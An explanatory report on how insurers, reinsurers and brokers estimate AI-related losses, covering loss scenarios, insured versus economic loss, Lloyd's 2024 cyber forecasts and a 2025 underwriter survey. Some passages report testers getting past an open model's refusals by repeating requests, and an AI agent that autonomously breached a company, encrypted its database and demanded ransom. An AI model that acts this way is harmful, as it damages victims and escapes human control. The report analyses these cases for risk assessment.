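# How Lloyd's, reinsurers and brokers estimate losses from generative AI

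## How insurers estimate losses that have not yet happened

In December 2023, a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, insurers had no exclusions specific to generative AI (software that produces text, images or computer code on request), according to S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Insurers brace for claims from generative AI surge* (2023). Ordinary business policies neither explicitly covered nor excluded its mistakes. Peter Hedberg of Corvus, an agency that underwrites cyber insurance (cover against hacking and computer failure), told S&P, "We're definitely insuring the effects of AI now," but did not yet know how policies would respond to claims.

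Insurers and the firms that work with them have since published several studies of what AI could cost them. Almost none of the publishers had claims to count, so they used expert opinion, surveys, incident records, simulations, tests of AI models and hypothetical claims. Some of the studies also cover AI agents, which are systems that take actions, such as making payments, without a person approving each step.

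### Who publishes the studies, and what they sell

In return for a premium, an insurer covers specified kinds of loss up to a maximum called the policy limit. Its underwriters decide which risks to accept and at what price. Reinsurers insure the insurers, taking a share of their losses. Swiss Re and Munich Re are among the largest reinsurers. Munich Re has also sold cover for underperforming AI models since 2018, under the names aiSure (for developers) and aiSelf (for users), so when it writes about insuring AI errors, it is partly describing its own product.

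Lloyd's of London is a marketplace rather than an insurance company. Its members, mostly corporate groups, put up capital and form syndicates, which accept the risks. A firm called a managing agent runs each syndicate and employs its underwriters. At the end of 2022 the market had 77 syndicates and 52 managing agents (Lloyd's, *How the market works*). A syndicate is not a legal entity; it forms for one calendar year and may then re-form (Lloyd's, *Understanding our marketplace*). The Corporation of Lloyd's oversees the market and looks after its reputation. Each syndicate chooses its own risks, so an estimate from Lloyd's does not show what any one syndicate expects to pay.

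The Lloyd's Market Association, which is separate from Lloyd's, represents 59 managing agents and members' agents, lobbies governments and regulators for them and drafts model policy wordings, according to its *Who We Are*. Lloyd's says one of the association's board's long-term objectives is to "increase the flow of profitable business into the market".

Brokers find insurance for customers and reinsurance for insurers, usually for a commission or fee, so they earn nothing on a risk that nobody will insure. In 2023 Gregory Eskins of Marsh, a large broker, told S&P that excluding clients wholesale because they might use generative AI would be inappropriate. Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, advises companies to pair their traditional policies with dedicated AI products, The Royal Gazette reported. Lockton Re, another reinsurance broker, wrote its study *Ready or Not* with Armilla, a company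 that sells AI cover. The gaps in cover that these firms describe may well be real, but the firms also earn money by filling them.

Catastrophe modelling firms license software that simulates thousands of possible hurricanes, earthquakes or cyber attacks and adds up the losses. They can sell a new model when a new peril emerges. Insurers have mixed motives, since presenting a peril as serious helps them justify higher premiums and narrower policy wordings, while presenting it as manageable helps them sell a new kind of policy.

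### What stands in for past claims

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 bakeries against fire. The insurer knows from its records that one bakery in 100 has a fire each year and that the average fire costs £50,000. The expected cost per bakery is 0.01 × £50,000, or £500 a year, and the insurer adds something for expenses, uncertainty and profit. This works because the records cover many years and the risk of a bakery fire changes little from one year to the next.

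Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, use six conditions to judge whether insurers can cover a risk:

- losses happen by chance;
- insurers can assess how likely and how large they are;
- losses are independent of one another;
- the worst possible loss has a ceiling;
- both sides can accept the premium;
- customers do not bring losses about deliberately.

Bakery fires meet all six criteria reasonably well. AI does less well on the second because there is little information from which to assess the risk. The Lloyd's Market Association had no market data on AI claims, so it surveyed underwriters in 2025. Many respondents found the questions hard to answer. They often could not tell whether a customer used AI, and insurers ask little about it when they sell a policy.

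Insurers still had few AI-related claims to study in late 2026. Allianz Commercial (2026), the business insurance arm of the German insurer Allianz, said AI would not rank among the top 20 causes of loss in current claims data. It was tracking some AI-related claims worth millions of euros, including accidents that claimants blame on defective vehicle safety systems and lawsuits by shareholders who allege that executives misled them about AI. It thought such cases could easily cost the insurance industry around $100 million.

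AI losses are hard to estimate partly because insurers may record the claims under cyber, crime or product liability, with nothing to mark them as AI losses. Most insurers are not yet set up to track AI-driven claims, as Hinton reported in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (2026). Allianz's *AI Risk* also describes a "grey area" where AI probably played a part but nobody can prove it.

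Allianz Commercial, which sells insurance to the executives it is warning, concludes that the confirmed claims are only a small part of the total. That is plausible, since poor labelling will tend to hide AI claims, but the evidence is consistent with almost any number of missing claims.

Even a good record of past losses may become outdated, because a liability claim can take years to settle and by then the customer may be using a quite different model. In a passage quoted by Asia Insurance Review, *Ready or Not* says that loss history becomes an unreliable indicator of AI's systemic risk.

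The studies often use a loss scenario in place of a record of past losses. An analyst describes a failure, assumes how many firms it hits and how much each one loses, and then works out which policies would pay and how much. For example, if a fault in an AI bookkeeping tool hits 10,000 firms, each firm loses £200,000, and insurance pays a quarter, insurers would pay 10,000 × £200,000 × 0.25, or £500 million.

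If each of those three guesses is wrong by a factor of two, the true loss could be as low as £62.5 million, if all three are too high, or as high as £4 billion, if all three are too low. Three fairly modest errors therefore produce a 64-fold range. The scenario also doesn't show how often such a loss would happen unless its author supplies a probability, which is another guess. The advantage of a scenario is that its guesses are visible, so a sceptic can change one and recalculate the loss.

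### The units of loss

Some studies don't report their results in money, and those that do may measure different kinds of loss. In another invented example, an architect uses an AI system to check the loads on a roof, the system gets them wrong, and part of the finished building has to be demolished. Rebuilding costs the client £3 million. The client also loses £1 million in rent, which the contract bars it from claiming back, and the architect's firm spends £1 million of staff time on new drawings. The economic loss, meaning the total cost of the event, is £5 million.

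The firm holds professional indemnity insurance, which pays when a professional's advice or service costs a client money. (Americans call it errors and omissions.) The client claims its £3 million. The firm bears the first £200,000 itself, which leaves £2.8 million, but the policy limit is £2 million and the insurer stops there. The insured loss is £2 million, or 100% of the limit. Had the firm bought a limit of £10 million, the figures would look like this:

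| | Limit of £2 million | Limit of £10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Economic loss | £5 million | £5 million |
| Insured loss | £2 million | £2.8 million |
| Share of the policy limit | 100% | 28% |

The first case is larger as a share of the limit and the second is larger in money paid, so an underwriter could correctly rank either one higher.

Economic and insured losses also differ widely in real catastrophes. The broker Aon put the economic cost of catastrophes in the first nine months of 2026 at $204 billion and the insured part at $91 billion, or about 45%, according to Beinsure's *Global insured catastrophe losses reach $91 bn during 9M 2026* (2026). In 2025 the uninsured share was 51%, the lowest on record, according to AAP's *Severe Convective Storms Now the Costliest Insured Peril of the 21st Century*. Insurers have no such history for AI, so they have no rule of thumb for converting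 the economic loss from an AI event into an insured one. A larger event can even cost them less: they would pay $5 billion for a $50 billion event if insurance covered a tenth of it, but $8 billion for a $20 billion event if it covered 40%.

A loss ratio is claims divided by premiums. If the architect's insurer collected £40 million in premiums that year, the £2 million payment adds 5 percentage points to its loss ratio. The same payment would add 50 percentage points at an insurer that collected £4 million.

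Ordinal scores rank possible events but do not express losses in money. The Lloyd's Market Association turned its underwriters' answers into two scores out of five, one for viability (roughly, how believable an event is) and one for magnitude (based on shares of typical policy limits), and multiplied them. A score of 4 ranks above a 2 but is not necessarily twice as bad. Multiplying also gives the same result for a highly unlikely event that exhausts the policy (1 × 5) and a highly likely one that costs very little (5 × 1), which a sensible insurer would treat differently.

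The output of a catastrophe model is usually a loss paired with a probability. A 1-in-200-year loss is the amount that losses have a 0.5% chance of reaching or exceeding in any given year. Such losses do not occur at regular 200-year intervals. If years are independent, the chance of at least one such year is about 5% over a decade and about 63% over 200 years. In a simulation of 10,000 years, the 1-in-200-year loss is the loss in the 50th-worst year. Unlike a scenario alone, this estimate includes a probability, but the result depends on which events the modellers included and how often they assumed those events would occur.

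Readers can't rank figures in these different units without more information. To compare a share of a limit with a sum of money, they need to know the limit. To estimate a whole market's loss from one policy's, they need to know how many policies would pay. A scenario with no stated probability can't be placed on a scale from 1-in-10 to 1-in-200, however large its total.

### Accumulation, silent cover and affirmative cover

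In the bakery example, about 100 of the 10,000 bakeries have fires in a normal year, and the insurer pays £5 million. If all 10,000 ordered their flour through one AI system, the system failed for a week, and every bakery claimed £5,000 for lost trade, the insurer would owe £50 million. That equals ten normal years of fire claims, although no single claim is large. Insurers use the term "accumulation" when many policies suffer losses from one cause at the same time. Insuring more bakeries makes total fire claims more predictable but increases the loss from a shared failure like this one.

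A similar real event was the outage at a major technology provider in November 2025, with losses estimated in industry assessments at between $5 billion and $15 billion, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*. Lloyd's monitors how such losses could build up by collecting returns from its syndicates on their total cyber exposure, liability scenarios and catastrophe model results.

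Silent AI cover is cover for AI-caused losses under a policy that neither mentions nor excludes AI. Suppose a garden centre has a liability policy that covers injuries to customers, and its chatbot advises a customer to mix two cleaning products. If the fumes put the customer in hospital, the insurer may well have to pay, even though it never considered that risk or charged for it.

After the NotPetya malware spread in 2017, insurers found that policies written without cyber attacks in mind might have to cover them. Lloyd's then required wordings for property treaty business (reinsurance of whole portfolios of property policies) to grant or exclude cyber cover expressly by 2020, as Leung and colleagues recount. Insurers have only begun to do the same for AI. Verisk, which drafts standard forms for American insurers, produced optional generative-AI exclusions dated January 2026, described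 in *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. In September 2026, most insurers' wordings still did not say whether they covered AI, according to Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*.

Affirmative AI cover names AI failure as an insured cause of loss. For example, a lender might buy a policy that pays if its loan-screening model makes more errors than an agreed rate. Munich Re's two products are of this kind. An insurer can add up its exposure under these policies, which it cannot easily do for policies that don't name AI, such as those it sells to garden centres. Claims under affirmative cover are also already identified as AI losses, so they could slowly build the record of such losses that insurers lack, if enough customers buy the cover.

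### The main studies, 2023 to 2026

- December 2023: S&P Global Market Intelligence interviews underwriters, a reinsurer and a broker about generative AI.
- 2024: Lloyd's' *Generative AI* considers how attackers and defenders could use language models, and what that means for cyber insurance.
- 2024: Swiss Re scores industries for AI risk, using incidents, past losses and patents.
- 2024: Munich Re explains how an insurer can cover the measured errors of generative models.
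- January 2026: the association publishes its survey of underwriters, which it announces in *LMA survey maps underwriters’ views of AI loss scenarios across key lines* (2026).
- Early 2026: Lockton Re and Armilla publish *Ready or Not*, which includes a worked claim over a chatbot.
- 2026: Gallagher Re's *Smart Systems, Blind Spots* looks at flaws in widely used models, as Bolivar reports in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*.
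- June 2026: Gallagher Re examines whether insurers can price AI models that they cannot properly evaluate.
- June 2026: Leung and colleagues compare 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions.
- November 2026: Aon warns of failures at major technology providers, as Visavadia reports in *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses* (2026).
- November 2026: Allianz Commercial publishes *Artificial intelligence: loss scenarios and claims developments*.
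- November 2026: Zurich, an insurer, and the University of St. Gallen study losses that spread across different AI providers, the subject of Rosanes (2026), in *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent*.

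## Lloyd's 2024 expert assessment of generative AI and cyber attacks

In March 2024 Lloyd's published *Generative AI: Transforming the cyber landscape*, an assessment of how criminals and hostile states could use large language models (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text and computer code) to attack computer systems. The assessment is based on judgement, and Lloyd's described no survey, simulation or claims data behind it. None of the 13 items in its reference list is about insurance claims. The results are written forecasts and ratings such as "high" and "low/medium". They don't include a monetary loss estimate, so an underwriter can't compare them with a 1-in-200-year loss or a policy limit. One forecast included dates, which have now passed.

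Lloyd's divided AI safety into three concerns: autonomy and advanced capabilities, meaning powerful systems that could endanger the public; harmful content, such as biased or false output; and malicious use by people. It excluded the first because it lacked figures or even qualitative information about the risk, though it said the subject would be important to monitor. It also excluded harmful content. The ratings and forecasts therefore mostly concern people who use AI to attack other people, and were not meant to cover events such as an AI agent wiping a company's database by mistake.

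### Three barriers, and how they fell

Lloyd's first identified three barriers that had kept such capable models from contributing more to cybercrime. The first was secrecy. Developers such as OpenAI did not release their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and cannot run without. The second was cost. Training Meta's Llama 2 took 3.3 million hours of computation and about $10 million, and even running a large model had until recently required a data centre. The third was developers' guard-rails: they filtered the training data, trained models to refuse harmful requests, and logged what users typed so that they could cut off anyone who asked for something dangerous.

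Open models weakened all three. The weights of Meta's first Llama model leaked soon after its announcement in February 2023, and in July Meta openly released the weights of the much stronger Llama 2. Hundreds of variants followed, some with the safety training removed. By September 2023 anyone with a MacBook could run a model offline that was about as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. A developer can't screen requests or close accounts when the model runs on somebody else's laptop. Lloyd's concluded that no meaningful safeguard would apply to criminals in the period ahead.

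That was too strong, because the newest closed models stayed out of reach for a while. By mid-2026 the best open models trailed the best closed ones at hacking tasks by four to seven months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models. Safeguards hardly hindered the testers. When the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, they asked again a few times and it complied. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with one of Anthropic's closed Claude models and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek, although DeepSeek did not get as far. Keeping weights closed still gave defenders some months, but the cost barrier had more or less gone.

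### The four drivers

Lloyd's next rated four drivers of cyber attacks, grading the evidence that AI was changing each one and the potential impact on losses. It did not define the grades, so "very high" shows where a driver ranks but not how many claims to expect.

| Driver | Evidence | Potential impact |
|---|---|---|
| Finding vulnerabilities | High | Very high |
| Planning and running campaigns | High | High |
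| Weighing risk against reward | Low | Low/Medium |
| Single points of failure, in the summary table | Low | Medium/High |
| Single points of failure, in the detailed box | Medium | Very high |

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets an attacker in. Finding one used to take a skilled person a long time. Lloyd's thought that models trained to read code could cut the cost of finding each flaw by orders of magnitude, even in places that people find very hard to search, such as device drivers and closed commercial programs. An attack usually needs several flaws in sequence to get in, move around and do damage, so having more of them makes every step cheaper. Defenders can run the same searches, but Lloyd's expected attackers to gain more because they have stronger incentives and don't need to persuade management, and because some old industrial software is difficult or impossible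 to patch.

The rating for campaigns depends on the cost of attacking each target. In a hypothetical example, a criminal spends $500 of effort on researching a small firm and writing it a convincing fake email. One attempt in 100 works, and a success brings in $20,000. The average return is $200, less than the $500 spent, so the criminal leaves small firms alone. If AI cuts the cost to $5, every small firm becomes worth trying. Lloyd's listed the tasks models could take over: collecting data on targets, shortlisting them, writing and translating the messages, faking voices and video, and chatting with the victim in real time. It noted that criminals had already breached several large companies by impersonating executives on video.

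*AI Is Changing Cybercrime* (Woods, 2026) describes a claim of this kind that the cyber insurer Coalition handled in 2026. An employee joined a Microsoft Teams call in which a deepfake (an AI-generated likeness) of the parent company's chief executive discussed a confidential acquisition in Asia. The employee then signed a fake non-disclosure agreement, checked the payment details with a law firm that did not exist, and sent $190,000 to an account in Hong Kong.

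On risk and reward, Lloyd's reasoned that criminals weigh what they can steal against the chance of getting caught. AI might help them remove identifying marks from their malware or plant misleading ones, but nobody knew whether a language model would be much use for laundering money or hiding from investigators. The low rating looks sensible in hindsight, since AI has not made victims more willing to pay ransoms. In Coalition's figures for 2025, reported in Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026), the average ransom demand rose 47% to more than $1 million, but 86% of victims refused to pay.

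Lloyd's expected OpenAI, Google and Microsoft to become new single points of failure, which are suppliers or components whose failure stops many firms at once, such as large cloud providers. An attacker who broke into one of these companies could steal everything its customers typed, steal the model itself, or quietly alter the model so that its answers favoured the attacker. Lloyd's also listed dangers that don't require a break-in. Models trained on the same data may share a hidden flaw, coding assistants may copy one vulnerability into thousands of programs, and insurers that use language models to choose risks could all make the same mistake without noticing.

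Lloyd's gives two different ratings for single points of failure, one in its summary table and one in a detailed box, and doesn't explain the difference. An editing slip seems the more likely cause, because the table and the box agree on the other three drivers. The two ratings might instead describe slightly different things, since the table's wording covers shared services in general and the box covers AI providers. Single points of failure rank third of the four drivers on the table's figures, but their potential impact ties for first on the box's. The discrepancy matters because this driver has the most direct bearing on accumulation.

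### Why Lloyd's expected most attacks to stay small

Because ratings of attackers' tools are not enough to determine whether losses will be large or small, Lloyd's also relied on an argument about motive. Most attackers want money, information or some other return, and an attack that spreads everywhere draws the attention of intelligence agencies. Attackers therefore hide their activity and hit no more targets than they need. In Lloyd's view, most cyber catastrophes happen when those controls fail and an attack spreads further than its makers intended.

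AI makes campaigns broader and more automated, which gives attacks more chances to spread beyond their intended targets, but it also helps attackers build better controls to contain them. Lloyd's concluded that what it called "manageable" catastrophes would become more frequent, though the increase would be smaller than for small losses. It treated state-backed attacks separately because a state may want indiscriminate damage, in which case it has no reason to contain the attack.

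Lloyd's expected AI to lower the barrier to entry and bring in less skilled attackers, who are presumably worse at containing malware. Yet in assessing catastrophes, it counted only the improvement in controls. The argument from motive also does not apply to accidental failures at AI providers, and Lloyd's accepted that these new providers would make catastrophes more frequent.

A case from 2026 casts some doubt on the assumption about profit. *The AI Ransomware That Couldn't Get Paid* (Hawley, 2026) describes an attack that researchers at the security firm Sysdig reported on 1 July. An AI agent broke into a company, encrypted its central database and left a note demanding Bitcoin, without human direction at any stage. It took more than 600 actions, and when an attempt to create an administrator account failed, it diagnosed and fixed the error in 31 seconds. But it kept no copy of the decryption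 key, so the victim could not have recovered the data by paying. Hawley compares the attack to NotPetya, whose ransom demand disguised sabotage.

The agent hit only one company, so the case does not show an attack spreading beyond its target. But the attack had no working way to make money, and the argument for containment assumes that the attacker wants to make money. It is hard to tell from outside whether somebody planned the attack that way or the agent made a mistake. The case also involves elements of both misuse by people and autonomy, which Lloyd's treated as separate categories.

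### The forecasts

Lloyd's drew four forecasts from all this:

- Small cyber losses would grow in frequency, severity and diversity for 12 to 24 months, then level off as defences caught up.
- Manageable catastrophes would very probably become moderately more frequent.
- The risk of such catastrophes was very unlikely to escalate sharply without massive improvements in AI, which industry oversight and governance made improbable.
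- State-backed cyber weapons would become more effective, but it was unclear how far this would raise the risk of a major catastrophe.

Two of these do not fit well with the earlier analysis. Lloyd's expected criminals' tools to outpace defenders', yet it forecast that defenders would catch up within two years. It also relied on governance to prevent massive improvements after describing how governance had broken down. The second point is partly defensible, because open release spreads existing ability, while a big jump would have to come from a few large laboratories that still controlled their models. But those controls restricted who could use a model and did little to slow the laboratories in building a better one.

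### AI hacking ability since 2024

AI models have become much better at hacking since Lloyd's was writing in early 2024. At that time, the best models completed just over 10% of AISI's apprentice-level hacking tasks, which suit someone with roughly one to three years' experience. By late 2025 they completed 50%, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

AISI also measures the length of tasks that models can complete, based on how long a human expert would take. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown nearly sixfold each year. Two models released that spring, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then beat the trend. Mythos Preview succeeded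 on every attempt at all six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, so AISI's test could no longer measure its limits. It also finished a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts, which AISI thinks would take an expert about 20 hours per attack.

Some experts doubt that Mythos Preview was a break from earlier models. In *Does Project Glasswing Expose P&C Industry's Glass Jaw?*, an article for actuaries, Weiss reports the view that skilled users could already have found many of the same flaws with earlier models. Weiss thinks that its ability to exploit flaws was newer than its ability to find them. AISI's simulated networks also had no active defenders, which real companies often have. These are fair reasons not to convert the test scores into expected claims. But Lloyd's forecast of "steady but incremental progress" was still wrong, because models went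 from completing a tenth of apprentice tasks to completing every eight-hour expert task in about two years.

In its third forecast, Lloyd's said that sharp escalation was very unlikely without massive improvements, which it wrongly judged improbable. Those improvements have since come, so although the forecast has not strictly failed, it no longer gives insurers reason to think sharp escalation unlikely. Weiss suggests that actuaries revisit their assumptions about how often attacks will happen, including those in catastrophe models.

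### Claims since 2024

The forecast for small losses is the easiest to check because it has a timetable. Lloyd's repeated the forecast in its press release *Generative AI is reshaping the cyber threat landscape*, dated 12 March 2024. Growth should therefore have ended between March 2025 and March 2026.

The figures for 2024, the first year, conflict. American insurers reported nearly 50,000 cyber claims, almost 40% more than in 2023, although the number of policies was flat, according to the *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) from the NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators. But Coalition's claims per policyholder fell 7% worldwide, according to its *2025 Cyber Claims Report* (2025). About three-quarters of the closed claims in the NAIC total ended without a payment. The regulators also changed the reporting form that year, which may have affected the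 count.

Risk & Insurance reported that Coalition's claims frequency rose 3% in 2025, to 1.54 claims per 100 policyholders, while the average loss fell 19% to $116,000. Together, these changes cut the cost of claims per policyholder by about 17% (1.03 × 0.81 ≈ 0.83). Over 2024 and 2025 combined, frequency fell by about 4%. Neither frequency nor severity matched what Lloyd's predicted for its growth period.

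Other insurers had a worse 2025. Cowbell, an agency that sells cyber cover, saw ransomware attacks rise 45% (Claims Journal, 2026). At Chubb, a large insurer, the average American claim from companies with revenue of $1 billion or more doubled to about $4.4 million (Insurance Journal, 2026). Chubb blamed the increase on business interruption and litigation, not on AI, and its average claim for small and medium-sized firms stayed stable.

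The clearer increases came later, towards the end of the growth period Lloyd's forecast and after it. Coalition's claims for business email compromise, in which an attacker gets into a company's inbox, became 30% more frequent in late 2025, and Woods says the rise continued into 2026. The underlying study, Coalition's *How AI is Impacting Cyber Risks* (2026), uses claims from more than 110,000 policyholders. Woods thinks automation is part of the cause, and points to EvilTokens, an AI-assisted phishing service that criminals have been able to rent since February 2026. Lloyd's high rating for campaign planning would suggest an increase in roughly this area. The claims are small, though, averaging $27,000 in 2025.

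Clients of the broker Marsh reported 48 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of May 2026 and 105 in the last two weeks of October, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026). Meredith Schnur, who leads Marsh's cyber practice in the United States and Canada, attributes a significant number of them to AI. The attackers mostly seem to be exploiting old weaknesses faster, such as unpatched software, whereas Lloyd's put more stress on a growing supply of newly found flaws.

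Two fortnights are a small sample, and a single breach at a shared supplier could account for many of the reports in one of them. Marsh also earns commission on cyber insurance. Even so, its figures and Coalition's both show an increase. Coalition's increase began within the 24 months in which Lloyd's expected growth, but Marsh's figures come from after Lloyd's expected the growth to stop. Lloyd's was probably right that AI would increase small losses but wrong about when they would level off, since on this evidence the growth came after the quiet period.

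The evidence supports only a "probably", because Lloyd's was forecasting the effect of AI, while the claims data reflect everything that affects losses. Flat claims in 2024 and 2025 could mean that AI did little for criminals, or that it helped them considerably but better defences offset the effect. Coalition attributes its smaller losses to stronger security and faster responses. Hinton reported that few insurers record whether AI played a part in a claim.

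Loss ratios are even less useful for tracking attacks, because they also depend on prices. The American cyber market's loss ratio rose to 53% in 2025, its second annual increase, according to the rating agency AM Best in Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026). But cyber insurance prices had been falling for two years. An insurer that pays $48 million in claims on $100 million of premiums has a loss ratio of 48%. If it cuts its prices by 10% and pays the same claims, the ratio rises to 53% with no increase in attacks.

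Nobody can yet judge the forecast of moderately more catastrophes, and doing so may take decades. Suppose manageable catastrophes used to happen once every ten years on average, and AI raised that rate by a quarter, to once every eight. The chance of at least one between March 2024 and December 2026 would rise from about 24% to about 29%. Whether or not one happened, observers would learn almost nothing about which rate was correct. Lloyd's also gave no starting rate and did not quantify "moderately", which makes the forecast even harder to test. Weiss mentions recent near misses involving the cloud providers Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure. The NAIC cites the CrowdStrike incident of July 2024, but that incident was not malicious, so it has no bearing on how AI affects attackers.

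The forecast about states is even harder to refute. Lloyd's said that cyber weapons would improve and that the effect on major catastrophes was unclear, and no events could contradict the second claim.

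## The 2025 survey of Lloyd's underwriters on AI losses

Lloyd's 2024 assessment focused on people who use AI to attack others and left out most of the harm AI can do by going wrong. In April 2025 the Lloyd's Market Association sent underwriters 31 questions about that harm, including bad advice, defective products, car crashes and computer systems that stop working. It collected answers into the third quarter and published the results in January 2026 as *Understanding AI Exposures*. CIR Magazine's *LMA maps out AI loss scenarios* describes it as the association's first report on AI loss scenarios.

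When the Lloyd's Market Association launched the survey, it explained its aims in *Understanding artificial intelligence risk in insurance products* (2025). It wanted to learn what underwriters knew about their customers' use of AI, and suspected that they knew less than they would like. It also hoped to identify scenarios that were unlikely or would cause only small losses, so that insurers and regulators could focus on more pressing ones.

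The association treats AI as software, so it considers AI part of cyber risk. For example, if a program adds too much of a chemical to drinking water, the water company is probably liable whether or not the program uses AI. The survey therefore defined AI broadly, as almost any automated system that, with little supervision, does work normally requiring human intelligence. This included self-driving cars, so the results are not specifically about generative AI.

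### The 65 scenarios

The Lloyd's Market Association wrote 65 scenarios in 10 classes of business. It invented some and based others on events that had happened or might have happened. Its underwriting committees then checked that each scenario was technically possible, even if improbable. The association published the full list as an annex. In the breakdown below, "casualty" mostly means liability insurance, and the "treaty" classes are reinsurance.

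| Class | Scenarios | Marked as removed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident and health | 4 | 0 | An AI-controlled water system contaminates drinking water |
| Aviation | 5 | 0 | An AI system fails to prevent a satellite collision |
| Financial and professional | 12 | 0 | Errors in algorithmic trading sink a firm's share price |
| Other casualty | 16 | 0 | Someone self-harms after talking to a chatbot |
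| Casualty treaty | 2 | 1 | Automated vehicles suffer a systemic failure |
| Energy | 8 | 0 | AI misses vegetation on a power line and a fire starts |
| Marine | 3 | 0 | An AI navigation system runs a ship aground |
| Property | 3 | 0 | A faulty smart thermostat damages fine art |
| Property treaty | 1 | 1 | Losses add up across many property policies |
| Other specialty, including cyber | 11 | 4 | An AI malfunction takes a company's systems down |

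The total reaches 65 only if it includes six scenarios that the association marked as removed. Two of the six were about losses adding up across many policies, one for casualty insurance and one for property. The other four were a power-grid failure, a lighting failure that cancels an event, and two about terrorism. Removing the six left property treaty reinsurance with no scenarios.

The association gave no reason for the removals. It kept the systemic failure of automated vehicles, described as a "major loss event", and a power cut to businesses caused by the failure of an AI-assisted energy distribution system. Both could hit many customers at once, but the association published no answers on how losses from different policies would add up.

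The association kept the scenarios vague to attract more answers. The professional indemnity scenario, for example, reads "AI produces erroneous advice/service to clients, causing a loss". That covers an accountant's wrong tax advice, a lawyer's reliance on a case that an AI system made up, and an architect's faulty drawings. These could differ enormously in cost, so two underwriters may have given different answers because they had different clients in mind. The association acknowledged that this limits how widely its findings apply.

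### Who answered

The association received 144 responses, 94% of them from underwriters. Some of the trade press mistook the responses for firms. Cueto's *Underwriters weigh AI loss scenarios in new study* refers to "144 managing agents", but the association represents only 59 firms. The association's press release says that the responses came "from managing agents", which is easy to misread.

The 144 responses may have come from fewer than 144 people. The association invited members to pick any scenarios they knew about and answer the questions for each, so one person could have sent in several responses. About 45% of the responses came from senior underwriters, heads of class or executives, and the rest from managers and team members.

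The Lloyd's Market Association did not report how much of the Lloyd's market these people represent, so a reader can't tell whether the answers came from most of the market or from a few interested firms. The association did report this for a different survey, about insurers' own use of AI, in which 39 responses covered more than 60% of the market's capacity to accept premiums (*LMA Survey on AI Risk Management*, 2026).

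Most scenarios drew too few answers to analyse. The association set a minimum of six and reported on the four scenarios with the most responses, the largest of which had up to 19. It did not give the number for each, but the percentages mostly give it away. In the accident and health scenario, the answers on loss size were 9.1%, 36.4%, 18.2% and 36.4%, which are 1, 4, 2 and 4 elevenths. By the same reasoning, professional indemnity had about 19 respondents, cyber 8 and product recall 6. These numbers are inferences, and a respondent may have skipped a question here and there. (One set of professional indemnity percentages fits 18 people better than 19.)

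If they are right, the four scenarios account for only 44 of the 144 responses. The other 100 or so were spread over as many as 61 scenarios, an average of fewer than two each. The association had hoped to learn which scenarios it could safely ignore, but it received too few responses to judge most of them. Six of the neglected scenarios concern claims against company directors. By November 2026, Allianz Commercial considered such claims one of the hidden sources of AI losses, according to Rosanes (2026) in *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns*.

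### The scores

Viability and magnitude are each out of five, so impact, their product, is out of 25.

| | Professional indemnity | Cyber | Accident and health | Product recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Wrong advice or service | AI malfunction stops a firm's systems | Self-driving car injures a passenger | AI-designed or AI-made product causes harm |
| Viability | 2.82 | 3.42 | 2.6 | 1.45 |
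| Magnitude | 3.8 | 2.87 | 3.15 | 3.15 |
| Impact | 10.72 | 9.82 | 8.19 | 4.57 |
| Said losses could reach the full limit | 58% | 25% | 36% | 50% |
| Called clients' risk management adequate | 89% | 87.5% | 73% | 83% |
| Respondents (inferred) | 19 | 8 | 11 | 6 |

The viability score came from three questions: whether customers were using AI in the way described, how widely they were using it, and whether it was making real-world decisions. These questions are mainly about adoption and none covers how often the AI gets something wrong, yet the labels on the scale run from "highly unlikely" to "highly likely" to occur. An AI system that made one mistake in ten million tax returns would score close to 5 for viability if every accountant in the country used it, while one that got every tenth return wrong would score close to 1 if hardly anyone did. The association claimed only that the score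 "touches on potential frequency".

This helps to explain the order. All the cyber respondents thought at least some customers already had AI built into their systems deeply enough for a malfunction to cause an outage, and a quarter thought most did. The association is more doubtful in its commentary, noting that AI search and data analysis tools are not usually connected to a company's operations closely enough to bring them down. Product recall scored lowest because half of its respondents thought manufacturers used AI this way in only a few cases, and another third didn't know. The association does not explain how it scored "don't know", which could matter a good deal with only six respondents.

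Of all the responses to the survey, 67% predicted wider use of AI within 12 months and 86% within two to three years. For product recall, the figures were 50% and 67%, so a low score in 2025 is a poor reason to ignore that scenario in 2027.

The magnitude score came from one question about how large a loss could be as a percentage of a typical policy limit. Respondents chose a band: under 2.5%, under 15%, under 50%, under 80%, or up to 100%. The association told them to assume the policy covered the loss. This was a sensible way to get comparable answers, but it removed the uncertainty about coverage, which is large because the model cyber clauses rated in Lloyd's Market Association's *Annex 2* (2026) range from full exclusion to full cover.

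The association concluded from the averages that respondents were "clearly not fearing full-limits exposure", but this is hard to reconcile with the individual answers. In professional indemnity, 58% of respondents thought a loss might use up the whole limit, as did half of those in product recall. That was the answer in a third of all responses to the survey. The answers may vary partly because the question asked about the "potential" size of a loss, which an underwriter could reasonably take to mean either a typical loss or the worst imaginable.

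### Recalculating the scores

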